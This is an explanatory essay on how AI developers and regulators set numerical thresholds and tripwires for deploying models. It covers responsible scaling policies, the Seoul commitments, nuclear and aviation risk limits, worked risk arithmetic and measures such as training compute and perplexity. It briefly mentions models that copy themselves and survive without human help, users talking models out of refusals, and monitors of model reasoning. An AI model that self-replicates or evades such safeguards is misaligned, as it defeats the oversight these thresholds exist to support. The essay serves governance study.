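# Numerical Thresholds and Tripwires for High-Stakes AI Deployment: How to Set Them and Why They Often Fail

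## What are thresholds and tripwires, and why set them before launch?

Some AI developers write down, before a system exists, what would make them hold it back. The condition may be a number, such as a score on a test of dangerous knowledge, or an event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Aviation and nuclear regulators already use fixed limits on risk. AI companies began publishing their own conditions in 2023.

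In March, a hypothetical company promises not to release any model that answers more than half of 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, unless it has first installed filters that block such answers. In September, its new model gets 104 right, or 52%. The company must decide by Friday whether to release it, the filters are six weeks from ready, and a rival launched on Tuesday. An engineer points out that four fewer correct answers would have kept the model within the limit, and that a second run might well produce that result. A biologist thinks the questions are easier than real laboratory work and that the limit should have been 70% from the start. Both may be right, but nobody raised these objections in March, when no launch was at stake.

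The line at 50% is a threshold, which is a preset value of a measured quantity at which a stated action becomes due. "Tripwire" is a broader term for any preset condition, with or without a number, that obliges someone to act when it occurs. Usage varies, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "threshold" for every predefined notion of risk that calls for further action, including those without a number.

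A sentinel event is a single occurrence serious enough to demand an investigation or a halt before anyone has estimated a rate. The term comes from healthcare. *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures*, which the American hospital accreditor The Joint Commission first adopted in 1996, defines it as an event that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm not caused by the natural course of the illness. "Sentinel tripwire" is not a settled term, but if it has a definite meaning, it follows the hospital usage and refers to a tripwire triggered by one grave event.

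### The five parts of a complete tripwire

A tripwire that could settle Friday's argument needs an indicator (the quantity or event that someone watches), a value or condition, a method of measurement, a required action, and a person who decides. The invented company had an indicator, a value and an action. The argument is entirely about two things it never wrote down, which are whether one run counts or the average of several, and whose reading of the result is final.

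METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a similar list in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It says a developer should specify limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability here includes outside verification and the procedure for changing the policy, as well as naming who decides.

A threshold is hard to apply when a part is missing. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI applications that were likely to "cause overall harm". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats this as a threshold of sorts, but a very vague one, because so much depends on how Google applies it. The promise specifies no quantity to watch and no level at which to stop, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a release had crossed the threshold. An indicator with no set value is only a little better, because a company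 can watch a score rise each month and find each increase too small to act on.

The test method matters because the same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on how hard testers try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set a trigger at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The model counted as over the threshold if it could succeed either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its training cost, using the best techniques then known. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack an ability until someone prompts it differently, trains it a little more or gives it tools. A developer with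 no rule on elicitation can therefore stay under a capability limit by testing lightly.

Sometimes a threshold doesn't specify what the company should do when it is crossed, so crossing it only starts a discussion that the company could have had without a threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework listed critical levels of capability and, separately, a range of protective measures, but Karnofsky notes that it left the company to match the two case by case. The outside experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what companies should do after a breach.

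Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might hold a veto or have to give permission. If the policy doesn't name a decision-maker, the decision is likely to fall to whoever runs the launch schedule.

### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the harm from an AI model that confidently, so developers mostly use capability thresholds, which mark a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs specified safeguards. Anthropic's threshold of 50% on the self-copying tasks is an example.

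A safeguard threshold sets how well a model's protections must perform. Karnofsky describes a simple version, in which a red team (people whose job is to attack the system's defences) tries to get dangerous help from the model, and the safeguards pass only if the team has zero successes.

An alert threshold is set short of the real limit, which leaves time to respond. If the invented company had set one at 35%, it might have gone off in June, and the filters might have been ready by September. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic applied this principle by committing to test for "warning signs" of the next level while a model was still in training. A margin is also useful because practical tests are usually easier than the real task. A model that passes may only be getting close to the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky recommends acting at that point. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers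 also builds safety margins into its risk tiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

All four thresholds can apply to the same release. The alert threshold triggers preparation, the capability threshold makes safeguards mandatory, the safeguard threshold tests whether they work, and the risk threshold, if there is one, limits the remaining danger. Companies' labels don't reliably show which type a threshold is. OpenAI called the limits in its 2023 framework "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do.

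### From the first policies to Seoul

The idea of tying AI development to such conditions came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a policy, effective 19 September 2023. It promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. In its statement for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the need for this by comparing the industry to a carmaker whose every new model might have an unexpected and dangerous power. OpenAI published its own framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

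On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and publish the resulting framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no mitigation could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

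These commitments are voluntary, and they leave the hardest decisions to the companies. A signatory may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The only requirement on a threshold's form is that someone can assess whether it has been breached, which rules out a promise like Google's of 2018. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work towards shared risk thresholds. The UK government added more organisations to the list of signatories in February 2025.

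### The case for deciding in advance

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave the clearest statement of the case in his 2024 paper. A developer making an if-then commitment agrees that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development until they are. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract this advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither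 deploy the model nor keep it.

Part of the appeal of thresholds is political, because people who disagree about when a given capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects it next year thinks the commitment will soon force real protections, while someone who expects it never to arrive thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing.

The stronger argument for setting thresholds before launch is that a company with a finished model has every incentive to read the evidence as showing that its risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that criteria fixed beforehand prevent the company from adjusting the standard to fit the result, though they base this on incentives rather than experiments. They also acknowledge a drawback: once the threshold is fixed, the company is under pressure to produce a low risk estimate, because it can't proceed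 without one. The engineer's second run is an example. Fixing the threshold early still seems worthwhile, since an outsider can check a measurement more easily than a company's private sense of what is tolerable.

Advance notice also gives people time to build safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that protections against biological or cyber misuse can need long preparation. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, credits it with the development of classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, which the company switched on in May 2025. Karnofsky (2026), who worked at Anthropic by then and had helped run the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a published goal got busy people with other priorities to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products, while others had to handle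 customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, rule on exemptions and bring partner platforms into line. Both accounts come from insiders and deserve some skepticism, though Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Finally, a written condition helps employees, auditors and governments hold the company accountable, because they can compare what it did with what it had said it would do.

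### The case against

People who set a condition before launch know less about the system than anyone will later. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023. It had modelled its AI safety levels on those for biological laboratories, which cover existing pathogens, but its higher levels covered systems nobody had built. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and defined only the next level in detail, promising to define each further level before training models that reached the one below. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also thought that setting conditions in advance was poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, which may be easier to notice and correct than to predict.

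By 2026 he had become more sceptical of binding promises, for reasons that came from working under one. The first was that the threshold turned out to be a wide range rather than a single point. Anthropic activated its stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The 2023 designs were based on the assumption that crossing the threshold would be a recognisable event that alarmed governments as well as the company, but no such event occurred.

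His second reason, which is harder to answer, is that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. A finding that a model had crossed one of the upper levels would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, lists the same incentive among the company's justifications for revising the policy. A commitment meant to protect judgment from commercial pressure can therefore concentrate that pressure on the people who evaluate the models.

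Some readers took this as a retreat. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, but said Karnofsky's own remarks had seemed consistent over time. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that he had written the 2024 paper on if-then commitments. Karnofsky's post maintains that the design always allowed for exceptions, and the record partly supports him. METR had suggested in 2023 that a developer might exceed its limits if less careful rivals were doing so, provided that it openly told its staff, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. His 2024 paper also mentioned such escape clauses. But requiring a company to announce an exception as an emergency is much stricter than letting it revise its commitments.

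Of a tripwire's five parts, his objections apply most to the required action, when that action is a long pause that one company must bear alone, and less to the exact value. They are no reason to leave open which test counts, how many runs to make or who reads the result. A company can write a rule beforehand even for results that fall in the wide band. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a limit, it applied the safeguards anyway. If the invented company had adopted that rule in March, it would have had to wait six weeks for the filters after a score of 52% with a disputed margin of error.

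## How does a tolerable level of risk become a number?

The invented company set its limit at 50% and its biologist preferred 70%, but neither gave a reason. To justify a limit, the company would have to start with how much harm people are prepared to accept, then work out how capable a model could become before it caused more than that. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and industrial safety have put figures on acceptable harm for decades, so AI companies can draw on their work for the first step.

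### Limits on harm in older industries

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for calculating the overall safety of an ordinary reactor until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted a first set of figures based on a comparison with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so it proposed that a nuclear plant generating the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two.

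In 1986, after two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups and a two-year trial, the commission defined tolerable risk as a proportion of the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. If other accidents kill 4 in every 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents may add up to 4 in 10 million. The commission reasoned that people near a plant would have no special cause for concern at this level, though it conceded that a larger addition would not necessarily be significant.

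The commission trusted estimates of an accident's effects on the public less than estimates of what would happen inside the reactor, so in its 1982 draft it added a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on large-scale core melts. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had already proposed that figure for serious core damage because it would limit accidents like Three Mile Island to about one every few decades across all the reactors the group expected. The commission left the core-melt limit out of its final statement but suggested, for further study, that large releases of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1987 the advisers arranged all these figures in a hierarchy, with the health objectives near the top and core melt at the bottom, where staff could use it in decisions about particular rules. A capability threshold for AI could similarly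 serve as a testable substitute for a limit on harm.

The Federal Aviation Administration set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one per 114,155 plane-years. The unit matters as much as the figure, because a limit per flight-hour allows more failures as traffic grows. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and stay within the limit. If it flew twice as much, it could have one every 10 years. A yearly limit for the whole fleet would instead require each aircraft to become safer as traffic grew.

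Britain's figures for tolerable risk came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry in 1986, thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Because the public had too little information to form an opinion, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE records that the word "tolerable" was itself new in this setting. Its 1992 document on nuclear power divided risks into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* later developed the scheme for workplace health and safety in general.

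In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is currently unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving.

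A limit on one person's risk does not distinguish a hundred separate deaths from a hundred at once. To make that distinction, regulators draw a line, called an F/N curve, on a graph of F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. Accidents above the line are intolerable. If the line falls tenfold in frequency for every tenfold rise in deaths, regulators are weighing large and small accidents roughly in proportion to the deaths they cause. A steeper line means they are especially averse to disasters. The American advisers wanted a little of that aversion and proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths.

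Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. For individual risk, many regulators share a limit of 1 in a million a year, but they seem to have mostly copied it from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the limit than it looks. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did one, using a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue.

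### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They propose that a company first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This indirect approach is necessary because risk estimates for AI are poor and much more uncertain than tests of capability. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

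The risk threshold is still worth having because it measures different dangers in the same units. A company that sets its cyber and biological limits separately could easily accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too loose compared with the risk threshold if the capability brings large benefits or the risk estimate seems unreliable. This is sensible while the estimates are bad, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion.

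Ideally, regulators would set the tolerable level of risk instead of the company. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to do so, and Campos and colleagues agree. But in early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance or had one imposed on it. In the meantime, they suggest expressing the tolerance as a described event with a numerical probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

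### From tolerable harm to a test score

Suppose a regulator tells the hypothetical company that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. This figure, chosen for easy arithmetic, is not strict, since British regulators treat the same frequency as unacceptable for a transport accident that kills 1,000 people.

The company next needs a threat scenario, meaning a specific account of who does what and where the model helps. It picks a small group without specialist training that tries to obtain and release a known pathogen. It estimates that 50 such groups a year would turn to its model, and that its filters would fail to stop 5% of them, so 2.5 attempts a year get through. To stay within the limit, the model can raise the chance of success by no more than 0.0001 ÷ 2.5, or 0.00004, for each attempt that gets through. That is 1 in 25,000. In general,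 while the probabilities are this small:

allowed added chance of success = yearly limit ÷ (attempts per year × chance of passing the safeguards)

| Attempts per year | Chance of passing safeguards | Attempts that get through | Allowed added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.00004 (1 in 25,000) |
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.000004 (1 in 250,000) |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
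| 50 | 100% (no working safeguards) | 50 | 0.000002 (1 in 500,000) |

If the number of attempts rises tenfold, the cut-off falls to a tenth of its previous value. A model that becomes popular with attackers therefore needs a lower cut-off, even if it is no more capable than before.

The last step, and probably the weakest, is to turn the allowed gain into a test score. No trial could recruit enough people to detect a gain of 1 in 25,000, so the company has to ask experts what gain a given score implies. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. In their example, the experts identify the cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The invented company's experts might judge that a model scoring 50% on its 200 questions would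 add 1 in 100,000 to an attacker's chances, and one scoring 70% would add 1 in 25,000. The biologist's cut-off of 70% would then be right, but with 500 attempts a year, even a cut-off of 50% would allow too much risk.

Campos and colleagues also run the calculation in the other direction. They pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of how well the safeguards work, and point out that a company can calculate any one of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards from the other two. If the company's model added 1 in 1,000 to an attacker's chances, the filters could let through only 0.2% of attempts.

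Definitions can change the answer as much as measurements do. If the filters stop 95% of single requests, but a group can rephrase and try 20 times, its chance of getting through is 64%, assuming each try is independent. The company therefore has to count groups, or count every request as an attempt. It also has to know whether its limit covers one company or all of them together. If sixteen companies each used up an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a yearly risk of 1 in 625. US rocket launch regulators dealt with a similar problem when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same.

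### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity would set several of these inputs more cautiously. They regarded virtually all safeguards at the time as unreliable, because users could talk a model out of its refusals or retrain it to drop them. They recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards entirely, as in the table's last row, where the cut-off is twenty times stricter. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor them or take them back.

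They also want a margin below the point of real danger. For openly released models, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. In general, they would act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". By "substantial" they mean more than detectable, so that a company isn't put at a disadvantage by running tests sensitive enough to pick up small effects. To account for uncertainty, they suggest that a developer require either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the limit. The second option is stricter, and it raises the question of how much testing would be needed to show that a model meets it. The NRC chose average estimates for its safety goals.

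Even so, their proposed thresholds contain few numbers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as the scientific literature and technical manuals. Elsewhere they give examples of numerical thresholds, but write the percentages as "x%" and "y%". They defend the approach as aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds. That may well be the right aim, but someone still has to choose the percentages.

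### When the steps depend on one another

The formula above treats all attempts as alike, which could badly mislead the company. Suppose 10 of the 50 groups are skilled and 40 are novices. A skilled group has a 20% chance of getting past the filters and a novice group has a 1.25% chance, so 2.5 attempts a year still get through. The model adds 1 in 10,000 to a skilled group's chance of success and 1 in 100,000 to a novice group's. The average gain across all 50 groups is 0.000028, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a yearly risk of 0.00007, which is within the limit. But most of the attempts that get through come from skilled groups, which also gain the most. If the company calculates the risk for each kind of group separately and adds the results, the total is about 0.0002, or twice the limit.

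A Bayesian network tracks such dependencies in a diagram. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, such as an attacker's skill, and arrows connect it to the quantities it affects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. When the modeller enters new evidence, such as a better test result or a real attack, the probabilities elsewhere in the network change to reflect it.

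Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose building cyber thresholds this way, using benchmarks, red-team exercises and other evaluations to estimate the probabilities. They try the approach on phishing, where attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money. They break the problem into parts such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how many they can send, and what countermeasures AI makes possible. They do not propose a single threshold.

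Their review of companies' cyber policies shows why a number alone may not be enough. Magic, an AI developer, set one of its thresholds at the point where a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This threshold is unusually concrete, so testers know what to look for. But it specifies only the skill, time and money needed for one attack. Without an estimate of how many such people would try, nobody can turn it into a yearly risk.

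The method has serious limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), by a wider group that includes some of the same researchers, draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare Bayesian networks with estimating the likelihood and severity of selected scenarios. Large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose model might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor, because the model operates in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but in September 2026 the group found no consensus on what that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of stable scientific agreement across the whole field.

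### Added to what?

The worked example limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right quantity for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They insist on stating it as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The American nuclear goals also limit the risk added to ordinary accident and cancer risks. One new reactor hardly changes that baseline, but every AI release can change the baseline for the next.

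Suppose that people using only the internet would succeed in 10 of every 100,000 attempts of the kind the company worries about. With the best models already on the market, they would succeed in 13, and with the company's new model, 16. The company's limit allows an increase of 4. The new model fails if the increase is measured from the internet baseline, because it adds 6, but it passes if the increase is measured from the models already on the market, because it adds only 3. The next model can then add another 3 and pass by the same comparison. After ten such releases, each within its company's limit, the chance of success has risen by 30 in 100,000, more than seven times the increase the limit allows.

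Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". They accept that comparing a model with others can be informative, but they would not let a developer rely on that comparison alone, especially to justify an open release on the grounds that its previous release was nearly as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues also ask whether to count models that rivals have not yet released. If every company counted them, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to do the same.

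The moving baseline, which some developers have written into their policies, has some merit. If an equally dangerous model is already freely available, holding back a second one may prevent very little harm. But the small effect of one company's restraint doesn't show that the total risk is tolerable. A baseline fixed at a particular date, or at what people could do without AI, lets developers keep track of the total. They can then declare an exception based on what rivals are doing, as METR suggested in 2023.

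### Are such figures falsely precise?

Multiplying guesses produces results that look more exact than they are. If the number of attempts might be three times higher or lower than 50, and the chance of passing the filters three times higher or lower than 5%, the allowed gain could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 225,000. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to yield a broad range like this instead of a single threshold. A company under pressure to produce a low estimate could choose assumptions that give one. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which should make it harder for anyone to steer the total.

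Older industries have this problem too. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, consultants in a field that has used HSE's regions for years, titled their paper *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The public can also misread the figures. Open University teaching material explains that a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, and that the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero.

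A limit stated in words still depends on guesses. Suppose the company drops its arithmetic and promises only to hold back models that give attackers "substantial" help, then decides that an added chance of 1 in 1,000 is not substantial. With 50 attempts a year and the same filters, it has accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 400, whether or not anyone does the multiplication. Campos and colleagues likewise argue that developers in general set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot understand. An outsider who thinks 50 attempts is far too low can challenge that figure, but would find it much harder to challenge the word "substantial".

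Given this objection, the calculation should not decide a launch by itself, but it is still worth doing. American nuclear regulators reached much the same position. In 1986 the commission ruled that its safety goals could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. The next year its advisers wrote of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but still thought that staff and industry would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

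That precedent supports Koessler and colleagues' compromise, but the commission's 1983 policy left sabotage out of its goals because the commission had no basis for measuring the risk. AI companies need help with the same problem, since the result in the worked example depends on how many people will try to cause harm on purpose. The company's staff are badly placed to estimate that number, so they would do well to publish the figure they used and ask a government with access to intelligence to correct it.

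## Which measurements can carry a threshold?

The invented company's experts turned a tolerable risk into a cut-off on 200 questions, but a different set of questions would have needed a different cut-off. A quantity used to set a threshold should change as the danger changes, and nobody should be able to change it much while the danger stays the same. A developer should also be able to measure it before making the decision that depends on it.

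None of the quantities that developers and lawmakers use, or have proposed, does well on all three counts.

| Quantity | Does it track the danger? | Can a developer measure it in time? | Can it move while the danger stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well each year | Yes, before training starts | Yes, because better methods need less of it |
| Perplexity | Loosely, and it misses gains made after the first phase of training | Yes, during training | Yes, with a different way of splitting up text |
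| Benchmark score | Fairly well, until models outgrow the test | Yes, in days | Yes, through filters, tools or light testing |
| Uplift trial | Most directly | Rarely, because it takes months | Not easily |
| Task length | Fairly well for independent action by AI | Yes, in weeks | Yes, depending on how testers score cheating |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California used the same figure later that year in its frontier AI law.

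Training compute is appealing as a measurement because a developer knows it early. The developer has to reserve the chips before training starts, and can estimate the total number of operations with a rule of thumb, which is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. An inspector could check the figure against chip and electricity records without assessing what the model can do. Larger training runs had also produced more capable models for years, and thresholds this high spared universities and start-ups. Outside estimates put the strongest models of 2023 above the European threshold but below the American one, which would cover only the next generation.

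Both lines become less informative as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms and data halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over three years later. A fixed line would then miss models as dangerous as the ones it originally caught. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research.

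A model that writes out pages of working before it answers can solve harder problems than one that answers at once. This extra computing happens after training, so it adds nothing to the training total, and a user who pays for more of it can get more ability out of the same model. California's law counts later rounds of training along with the original run, but not computing at run time. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the operations.

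Training compute is therefore a decent way to choose which models a regulator should examine. The European act uses it in roughly this way, since a developer can contest the presumption. But compute is a poor way to decide whether a particular model may launch.

### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. It describes the model after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and before the further training that makes it a useful assistant.

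Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

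Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that always split its probability equally between two tokens, one of them correct, would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which it kept out of the training data. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the first, and the "typical probability" is a geometric mean.

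| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (the window ahead) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

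Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that last window but admits he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, points out that he set no first limit and no date.

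The invented company derived its limit from a tolerable number of deaths, but nobody derived the 0.7 limit that way. Pachocki argues that surprising abilities appeared as the score fell, so more will probably appear as it falls further, and developers should prepare before they get there. That is a reasonable argument for stopping somewhere, but it gives little help in choosing where. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which score.

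Pachocki concedes much of this. He writes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, so a developer can't tell from a score of 0.76 whether a model will be better at algebra or at malware. He also doesn't know how low the score can go. No text is fully predictable, so log-perplexity cannot reach 0, and near the floor a small improvement would mean a large gain in ability. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would close more than a third of the remaining distance if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, but only about an eighth if it were 0.3.

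He also concedes that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each uses its own training and test data. The scores also depend on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 250 in both cases. The first model splits the file into 250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 1.0. The second splits it into 325 shorter tokens and gets 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. They seem to be right about the tokens, since dividing by characters instead gives both models in the example 0.25. It's harder to find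 test data that no company has trained on and every company will accept. In any case, no figures from other labs are available to compare, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

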